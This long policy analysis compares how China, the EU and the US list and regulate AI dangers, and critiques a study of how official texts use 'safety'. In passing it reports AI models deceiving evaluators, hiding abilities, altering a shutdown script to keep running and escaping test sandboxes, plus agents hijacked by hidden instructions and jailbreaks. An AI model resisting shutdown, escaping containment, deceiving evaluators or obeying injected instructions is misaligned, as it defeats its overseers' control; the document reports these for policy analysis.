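Diplomats often like vague words because they let governments sign a text without settling every disagreement. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored, according to Concordia AI. The Chinese version has 安全、可靠和值得信赖, roughly "*anquan*, reliable and trustworthy", which loses the distinction between "safe" and "secure". This did no obvious harm, because the resolution did not require safety or security tests. Sheehan makes a similar point about the Bletchley Declaration, which placed no new requirements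 on its signatories. China could sign partly to keep its place in international talks, whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text.

The opposing worry is that a vague agreement hides a disagreement until people have to act. Xiao Qian of CISS warns in the June essays that governments may find it hard to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this uncertainty could be destabilising in a crisis. She is writing about ambiguous events, but ambiguous words would make those events harder to interpret. Suppose Beijing told Washington that one of its AI systems was *shikong*. American officials might prepare for a model spreading across the internet when Beijing meant a faulty system that engineers had already shut down, or a leak of weapons knowledge.

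No publicly known AI crisis has resulted from a translation problem, so this danger remains hypothetical. A shared vocabulary would not guarantee an agreement. The five recognised nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, through a working group led by China, but have not reached a five-way arms control agreement since.

Vague terms do little harm in a declaration, but they cause problems in a promise to test models or report accidents, because officials have to decide whether a particular case counts. Negotiators can avoid much of the problem by describing events. "A model has copied itself to a server outside the company" means much the same in Chinese, English and German, and nobody has to decide whether it is a matter of safety or security.

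## What each government lists as an AI danger

Of the three governments, China has the longest official list of AI dangers and has revised it every September since 2024. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice has a short list for the most capable models, and the AI Act has a separate list of high-risk uses. The US government has no single list, so readers have to piece one together from the 2025 AI Action Plan and CAISI's published evaluations.

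### China's 26 risks

The Chinese list comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks. It classes 13 as "inherent" in the technology, including bias, leaked data, false output and disruption to the supply of chips and software. TC260 blames the supply disruption on "certain countries". The other 13 risks arise when people use AI.

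The second half of the list begins with "information and content safety", which covers false information, privacy leaks and threats to "ideological security". It continues with cyberattacks, crime, and help for non-experts who want to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The last of the 26 risks is an AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. TC260 put this risk under "ethical risks", right after AI's effect on traditional views of employment, fertility and education.

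TC260 also proposed countermeasures, which roughly show how much thought it had given each danger. For weapons, it recommended that developers keep sensitive material out of the training data and be able to trace what customers do with a system. For ethical risks, it recommended that developers filter out discrimination and that systems in key sectors have emergency controls. These controls might stop a faulty system in a power station but would do little about one that had already copied itself elsewhere.

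### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

Version 2.0, from September 2025, has a third category called "derivative" risks, meaning the effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment. Examples include job losses and pressure on energy supplies, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Version 2.0 warns of "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor", in the translation quoted in Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), whereas the first version mentioned employment only vaguely.

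The main addition on misuse was an explanation of how a chatbot could help a terrorist. Models are trained on very broad data that may include basic knowledge about weapons, and some systems can also look up more. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models absorb such knowledge in modern training. The proposed remedy, excluding sensitive data, was already in version 1.0. TC260 also warned for the first time that criminals could use open-source models to train "malicious models". It proposed assessing security flaws more thoroughly, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It is hard to see what else TC260 could have proposed without discouraging the open models that Chinese companies are known for.

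TC260 made the loss-of-control scenario more dramatic and more prominent. It now says that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence and then seek resources and power. A new governing principle includes "preventing loss of control", and an appendix says that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. Operators should have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These are sensible precautions, but the emergency controls work only if the AI does not prevent operators from using them.

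Version 2.0 also grades risks on a five-level scale, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Because two of these three factors concern use, a very capable model that its developer had not yet released could get a reassuring grade, even though several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests.

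TC260 partly addressed this in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, ten days before Xi's summit with Trump. The framework treats some loss-of-control behaviour as a present defect. It lists models that break rules, gain system access without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions alongside false output as risks inherent in models. A box describes reported cases, including a model that altered a shutdown script to keep working and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself recursively. The list of application risks now begins with agents, robots and cyberattacks, whereas version 1.0 began with content.

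TC260 has not changed its order of priorities to match, and still calls promoting innovation the 第一要务, or "first priority". The framework is not mandatory, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, according to the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

### AI in China's emergency plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the country's existing emergency system is a useful foundation for dealing with AI catastrophes. The system, known as "One Plan, Three Systems", dates from the early 2000s and combines advance planning with institutions, procedures and laws. Officials responding to an AI accident would therefore already have a chain of command.

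Governments plan for unlikely disasters as well as likely ones, and an "AI security incident" could be a hospital software failure that kills nobody. A LessWrong post also titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* therefore goes too far when it infers from the plan that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. A key standards body later issued guidelines on AI emergency response, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The guidelines cover whom to contact but include little on what to do if a model is copying itself.

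### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide that helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It names four systemic risks that a provider must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** A model makes an attack or accident easier, or makes its effects worse.
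- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** A model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But discrimination and privacy, which are prominent in the Act's rules on high-risk systems, are not among the four.

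The first three risks closely resemble those that American developers had already promised to test for, and the drafters drew on those companies' policies. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of AI. The industry had less influence on the fourth risk, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks three months earlier.

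TC260 lists a similar danger called "cognitive warfare", which covers fake news and social media bots. The Chinese version is mainly about harm to a state's sovereignty and social order, while the European one is mainly about harm to the people whose beliefs are distorted. A campaign of fake videos before an election would count under both.

### American dangers: misuse and the rival

The AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks", including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Its biosecurity section recommends that institutions that receive federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan also mentions fake evidence in court, retraining for workers displaced by AI, and models with an ideological slant.

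The American plan, *Winning the Race*, treats losing to China as the main danger. It argues for exporting American AI partly so that allies do not come to depend on a rival's technology. TC260 has a similar worry about China's dependence on foreign chips. Both governments list dependence on the other's technology as a danger, but would like other countries to depend on their own.

CAISI's published evaluations reflect the same concern. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found weaknesses that would be serious in any developer's model. The centre tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek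 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In late 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic that covered biology and cyberattacks. CAISI still tests American models too, so its published work on Chinese models shows only part of what worries its staff.

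### The lists side by side

The table compares TC260's framework, the AI Act and its Code of Practice, and the American plan together with CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. "Central" means officials return to the danger repeatedly or organise much of the text around it, and "listed" means they name it. The distinction requires some judgement. Chinese section numbers refer to version 1.0 unless the table gives another.

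| Danger | China | EU | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | Central: 3.2.1(a), 3.2.3 | Listed: Act, Article 50, on deepfakes | Listed: plan, on synthetic media in court; DeepSeek evaluation, on Party narratives |
| Social instability | Central: 3.2.4(b); "derivative" risks in 2.0 | Listed: Act, Article 3(65), harm to "society as a whole" | Absent |
| Discrimination | Listed: 3.1.1(b), 3.2.4(a) | Central: Act, Article 10 and Annex III | Absent; the plan objects to "ideological bias" instead |
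| Privacy | Listed: 3.1.2(a) and (d) | Central: Act, Article 5, limits on facial recognition | Absent, except as a condition on sharing scientific data |
| Jobs | Listed: hinted at in 3.2.4(b), explicit in 2.0 | Absent; Annex III covers hiring, not job losses | Listed: plan, on American workers |
| Cyber attack | Listed: 3.2.1(d); central in 3.0, 2.2.3 | Central: Code, Appendix 1.4 | Central: plan, on national security risks in frontier models |
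| Biological weapons | Listed: 3.2.2(c) | Central: Code, Appendix 1.4 | Central: plan, on biosecurity |
| Loss of control | Listed: 3.2.4(c); central in 3.0, 1.5 and 2.1.1(d) | Central: Code, Appendix 1.4 | Absent by name; the plan funds research on AI "control" |
| Dependence on foreign technology | Listed: 3.1.3(c) | Absent | Central: plan, on exports to allies |
| Losing the race | Absent | Absent | Central: plan, title and introduction |

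"Absent" means only that a danger does not appear in these documents. In its economic strategies, the European Commission does express worry about foreign technology and about falling behind. Chinese leaders also discuss the gap with the United States, as Xi did in April 2025.

### From conception to list

A government that sees AI mainly as something to apply will look for danger after deployment, such as in what a chatbot tells people or what a faulty system does to a factory. In *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) explicitly links application to safety. It describes AI Plus as a flywheel in which innovation and application drive each other, and says that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" (安全内核).

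A government that sees AI as a race will worry about its rival and about people who might turn a powerful model into a weapon, while one that treats AI as a product will worry about defects and about people whose rights a defective product could violate. The table fits these expectations fairly well. Discrimination and privacy, the two dangers central only in Europe, are both about rights, and the two central only in the United States are both about rivals.

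Who wrote each list explains some of these differences, apart from how each government conceives of AI. TC260 sets cybersecurity standards for an internet regulator, so it would probably have written a good deal about content and data even without the State Council's AI Plus initiative. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has reason to care whether customers buy American products. The four European risks come from a group of outside experts, and the list might have looked different if the Commission's product-safety officials had written it.

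### Dangers in unexpected places

The American and Chinese positions on loss of control are almost the reverse of what their conceptions of AI would suggest, although this is the danger where one would expect conceptions to have the clearest effect. The American government now calls all AI "Super Intelligence" but does not list losing control of it as a danger. The American plan admits that researchers poorly understand how frontier systems work, but it presents this mainly as an obstacle to using them in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The Chinese government has made loss of control part of a governing principle, even though it mostly describes AI as a tool.

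One possible reason is that the Chinese drafters listened to scientists. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Interests may also matter, because a country slightly behind gives up little by warning about the most advanced systems, while an American official who listed loss of control would supply an argument for slowing down.

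Chinese specialists also disagree about how much the danger matters. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control linked to AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it judged this unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That ranking is reasonable if the estimate is right, but poor if AI improves faster than the think tank expected, because the countermeasures take years to develop.

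American biosecurity policy is a milder exception. Fear of biological weapons fits a national security view of AI, but DNA screening burdens American laboratories and does not hold back China, so a government that cared only about winning would leave it out. The White House may have found screening easier to accept because it regulates DNA sales rather than AI developers.

American and Chinese government documents both treat a chatbot's politics as a security matter. A Chinese chatbot that fails its political test cannot launch, whereas CAISI only published a report when it counted Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers.

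China also warns about its rival's AI, though TC260 does not list the danger under that name. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 made the point more neutrally that month, writing that uneven AI development upsets the balance of power in cyberspace.

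### Listing a danger and acting on it

A government can list a danger for years without it affecting any company. In China, the rules with legal consequences still concentrate on content. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the national standard on generative AI, in force since November 2025, has five categories of risk: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to certain fields. Discrimination has its own category, so China acts on it more than its place in the framework suggests. The standard does not include self-replication or biological weapons.

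New legislation has not closed the gap. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a draft AI Law, but the 2025 plan referred only to "advancing legislative work". A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that imposes no new legal requirements. In 2026 several leading legal scholars proposed a comprehensive law that would cover extreme risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. That August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

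Chinese officials have moved faster on AI agents, probably because agents were already causing trouble. In February 2026 the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions of OpenClaw, an agent that had spread quickly in China, and the national cybersecurity emergency team issued its own warning in March. In May the internet regulator and other agencies released guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, which is much narrower than an AI competing with humanity but is something engineers can work on this year.

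The EU's short list is part of a voluntary Code, but the AI Act itself imposes the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the Code is an accepted way for companies to show that they comply, and those that decline to sign must show it some other way. On paper, the EU has therefore gone furthest in obliging developers to address loss of control.

The American list depends mostly on cooperation from developers, and the biosecurity recommendation has no force until agencies write it into their grant terms. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know how to test frontier models are often not the people with the power to regulate them. This gap helps explain how a danger can be prominent in a technical document, such as TC260's, but missing from the rules.

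### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a safety pledge that is broader than the state's content rules. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for weaknesses before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and research frontier safety. Their pledge is weaker than the one Zhipu and a group of mostly Western developers made at the Seoul summit that May, because it does not commit companies to halt development or deployment at any level of risk. The Seoul signatories promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below them.

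In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, under which developers set "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, which are very close to the four risks on the EU's list. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models that summer and found that none had crossed a red line.

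That result is now out of date. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which does its own monitoring of frontier models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it found that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The Concordia and Shanghai framework is voluntary, and the national standard requires nothing comparable. Some companies do more than the state requires. In the autumn of 2026, ByteDance set up a safety department and Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. But Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 when the model bypassed a testing sandbox in August.

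## One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and plans to offer it as a chatbot in Europe, the United States and China. The example is realistic, since Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is almost the same size. In December 2026 the company would have to notify the European Commission, probably before training had finished. It would have no specific duties under US federal law or California's law on frontier models. In China it would have to test the chatbot's answers on thousands of questions before launch.

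### How much computation?

European and Californian legislators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as a stand-in for capability. For a model like this one, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The company's model therefore needs

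6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. If this one used 40 billion per token, its compute would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴, a tenth as much, and it would fall below the EU's threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either this formula or an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. If the company used Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, as in one of the Commission's worked examples, it would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for six weeks.

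The Commission wants estimates to be accurate within 30%. If this one is, the true figure is between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁵. That whole range is above the European threshold and below the American ones, so a more precise estimate would not change which thresholds the model exceeds.

The definition of training matters more. The company must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even samples it throws away. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model that this one was "distilled" from, or trained to imitate. The exclusion for distillation is a weakness, because a distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability with little officially counted compute.

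### The European Union: above the threshold

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training the company's model took 360 times that many operations. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

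The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed this threshold. Since companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run.

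The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. The ordinary duties on documentation and copyright still apply, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

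The company can contest the classification, and in late 2026 it would have a reasonable case. The European Commission judges "high-impact" against the most advanced models of the day, and a model comparable to one from mid-2024 is now well behind them. The company would have to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and keep meeting its duties while the Commission decided. It could not argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

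### The United States: below the threshold

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The company's model used 36% of that, so the company would not have had to report on it even if Trump had kept the order.

The company now faces no federal requirements specific to advanced AI, although ordinary laws on matters such as fraud and exports still apply. Trump's order of June 2026 replaced the compute threshold with a secret benchmark, but only for a voluntary scheme. The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, Pillsbury, points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Officials finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House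 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the scheme would cover the company's model.

States have gone further. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To reach that figure, the company would have to use almost twice as much compute on further training as on the original run. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold.

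### China: no threshold

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply when a company offers a generative service to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot could, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Technical documents set out the practical requirements, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains.

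China's main document on testing generative AI was TC260-003, issued in February 2024, until a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The new standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025, translated by CSET), keeps the earlier document's question-bank sizes and pass marks for a chatbot's answers.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
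| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of the 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

With the smallest samples allowed, the chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It would also have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the company cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse all political questions.

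The company must also check its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Staff must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of the data, which for this model would be very roughly 1.5 trillion tokens, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

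Although the standard is nominally voluntary, companies must submit their keyword lists and test questions when they register, according to Concordia AI. CSET (2025) questions how closely Chinese companies will follow such standards while they rush to release new models. Even so, China's system is the only one of the three with numerical pass marks for a model's behavior. European law requires risk assessment and mitigation but sets no score a model must reach.

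### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how the company's duties would change if one fact about the model were different. Each row starts again from the original model.

| Change | EU | US federal law | California | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Systemic-risk duties | No specific duties | No frontier-model duties | Filing and content tests |
| Use only in the company's own factory | Duties probably remain | No change | No change | Filing and content tests no longer apply |
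| Release of the weights | Duties remain, with no open-source exemption | No change | No change | Unclear for the release itself; public services built on the model still need to file |
| Ten times the compute | Same duties, but harder to contest | No automatic change | Frontier-model duties begin | No change |
| Dangerous biology capability, clean political content | Company must assess and reduce the risk | No change | No change at this size | Model could still pass |

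**Use only inside a factory.** If the company is a carmaker that uses the model only to find faults on its own production line, China's generative AI rules do not apply, because they cover only services offered to the public. Its rules on data and workplace safety still do. This suits the government, which wants AI in as many factories as possible.

In the EU, a company can "place a model on the market" without selling it. The Commission counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. Using a model to run a car production line or assign workers' shifts would probably qualify, but using it to summarise old maintenance notes might not.

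**Release of the weights.** Weights are the trained values of a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The EU exempts many open-source developers from duties on technical documentation, but not developers of models with systemic risk, so releasing the weights would not exempt the company.

Someone who modifies the model usually becomes its legal provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations here. The Commission expects a modification on that scale to significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But people can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute, so these rules don't cover most people who make an open model more dangerous.

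China's rules are less clear on open weights because they are written for services. A company that builds a public chatbot on the released model has to file it. A section of the national standard on models that run on a user's own device also requires providers to activate the service through official channels, review its output with keyword lists and send security updates when the device is online. Concordia AI thinks this section could apply to some open-source models but notes that it is unclear how officials would enforce it. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin have proposed exempting some open-source developers from registration if they make no money from the model, publish more than its weights and fix vulnerabilities that users report.

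With ten times the compute, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the model becomes a frontier model in California. The company must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

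A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the company's internal use of the model, so a large developer could not avoid the requirement by using the model only in its own factory.

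The EU duties would stay the same, though the company would find it harder to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Chinese tests would use the same minimum number of questions. The federal scheme would become relevant only if the extra compute made the model much better at cyberattacks.

**A dangerous biology capability.** Suppose tests show that the model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, while its answers on Chinese politics comply with China's censorship rules. This is the most worrying change, and only the EU would clearly require the company to act on it.

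Chinese officials could approve the chatbot because biological weapons are not among the standard's 31 risks. The standard does cover the promotion of terrorism and harm to national security, and it requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions, so the chatbot would probably have to refuse someone who openly asked for help with mass murder. But the tests do not measure how much the model could help a patient user who hides the purpose of their questions.

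California's SB 53 was written partly to address expert-level help with biological weapons, but the model is too small for the law to apply. Legislators recognised this gap, writing in the bill that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. The federal benchmark would not detect the problem either, because it measures cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department's testing centre might, if the company agreed to a test.

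The EU's protection has a gap too. If the company had already persuaded the Commission that its model was no longer among the most advanced, the systemic-risk duties would no longer apply. The company would have to notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision changed substantially, and the Commission could designate the model on other grounds. But because the category is defined by comparison with the best models, a model can drop out of it as others improve, even if it is as dangerous as before.

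### What a pass means

These results differ because each set of rules covers a different thing. China regulates AI as a service to the public, while the EU regulates it as a product on its market and adds duties for the most capable models. American rules for advanced AI focus on capability, which California estimates from compute and Washington plans to measure with a secret cyber test.

The Chinese and European choices match those governments' conceptions of AI, but the American ones match less well. A government that believes in a race to superintelligence has good reason to measure capability. Yet the only binding American thresholds come from individual states, and California's governor rejects even the term "Super Intelligence".

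Compliance with one set of rules is therefore weak evidence of compliance with the others. Passing China's tests shows that a sample of the model's answers was mostly free of prohibited content. Compliance in the EU shows that the company has assessed certain risks and reduced them to a level it can defend to the Commission. In California, compliance shows mainly that a large developer has published a safety plan and followed it. A regulator in Brussels would learn almost nothing from the Chinese test results about whether the model could help someone make a virus.

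### Are the rules converging?

One objection is that these differences are temporary, since European and Californian rules already overlap considerably. Both use compute thresholds, require large developers to assess severe risks and report incidents, and cover some internal use. Both address similar dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company could use the same biology evaluation for its European risk assessment and its Californian transparency report.

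The thresholds could also move closer together. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, taking international standards into account. The European Commission, which calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, can adjust its threshold or add benchmarks.

Congress could speed this up or reverse it. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That blocking power would be close to the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market. The draft would also override state AI laws, and a bipartisan House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If Congress suspended SB 53 without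 replacing it, the United States would lose the rules that most resemble Europe's.

The objection is much weaker for China. The national standard covers discrimination, copyright and personal data, as European rules do, and requires companies to look for hidden backdoors in their models. But the Chinese texts that come closest to addressing Western worries about frontier models are voluntary. When officials turned the 2024 technical document into a test that is binding in practice, they added rules for models on phones and other devices but none on biological weapons or self-replication. They could add such a rule without a comprehensive AI law, by adding a 32nd risk to the standard's list and requiring companies to test for it before they register.

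## What studies of the documents measure

Two detailed studies of how much official AI documents differ suggest opposite answers. Guo and Zhang mapped which words occur near each other in European, American and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, and concluded that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. In a May 2025 review of 44 American and Chinese documents, Siddiqui and colleagues found mostly the same concerns about risk in both countries.

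### How the word map works

The texts Guo and Zhang studied include the EU AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement. They joined set phrases such as "high risk" and "conformity assessment" into single units, called tokens. They then moved a window of 15 tokens through each government's texts, one token at a time, and counted two terms as occurring together if both were in the window. They chose 15 because that is roughly the length of a complicated policy clause.

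Common words often share a window by chance. To correct for this, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 1 for words that only appear together, 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, and −1 for words that never appear together.

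Suppose a car manual produces 1,024 windows, with "safety" in 128 of them and "brakes" in 64. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about 8 windows. If they appear together in 32, that is four times as many as expected by chance, so the top of the formula is log₂ 4 = 2. The bottom is −log₂(32/1,024) = 5, and the NPMI is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

Guo and Zhang removed the weak pairs and linked the remaining terms in a network of about 50 for each government. For a few important terms, including "AI" and "safety", they kept even weak pairs if the words occurred together often enough.

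Guo and Zhang then measured how central each term was. Degree centrality is the share of other terms to which a term is linked. "Risk" is linked to 19 of the 49 others in the American network, which gives 0.388. A term's eigenvector centrality is proportional to the sum of the scores of the terms it is linked to, so a term with few links can still score highly if they lead to central terms. Guo and Zhang treat degree centrality as a sign of what a government sees as the problem, and eigenvector centrality as a sign of the mechanisms it uses to deal with that problem.

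| | EU | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest degree | "high-risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generation/synthesis" (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" by NPMI | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | "stability" (0.242) |

In Guo and Zhang's interpretation, Europeans use "safety" to mean that a product will not injure anyone, Americans use it to mean that a system works reliably under stress, and Chinese officials use it to mean that society stays orderly.

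Guo and Zhang call this condition "structural incommensurability". To coordinate, regulators need a way to convert one country's results into another's, as people convert miles into kilometres. They argue that no such conversion exists, because the EU measures effects on rights, the United States measures harm sector by sector, and China measures threats to order. They accept that officials can read each other's texts and agree on principles. But they argue that the same word can set off different procedures in each place, and that technical adjustments cannot fix this even if every government wants to cooperate.

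### Checking the word map

Guo and Zhang's published window counts show that very little text supports the American result. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows. "Robustness", the word closest to "safety", is in exactly 15, so it appears to occur only once. "Safety" is in 14 of those windows, as expected if the two words were side by side. "Reliability", the second-closest word, is also in 15 windows and may come from the same list. The claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property could therefore depend on a single sentence.

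Among American terms that appear in at least 100 windows, "product" is the closest to "safety". The two words appear in the same window about twice as often as chance predicts in the American texts, and about one and a half times as often in the European texts. This fits poorly with Guo and Zhang's association of product safety with Europe.

The European result is much firmer. "Health" occurs 83 times, partly because the AI Act repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together. The Chinese result is in between, since "stability" appears in 135 windows, which requires at least nine uses of the word.

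The scores are also hard to compare across countries. The formula implies that *anquan* is in about 37% of the Chinese windows, while "safety" is in 22% of the European ones and 14% of the American ones. When a term is that common, even words that always appear with it get low scores. Every window that contains the Chinese term for "rights and interests" also contains *anquan*, yet the pair scores only 0.225. In the European texts, "health" scores 0.517 although more than a quarter of its windows don't contain "safety". The scores can rank words within one government's texts, but they don't show that Europeans connect safety with health more closely than Chinese officials connect it with stability.

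Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that holds the Chinese network together. It is linked to 14 of the 49 other terms, but "safety" also has 14 links in both the European and the American networks. *Anquan* ranks first in China because the other Chinese terms have fewer links.

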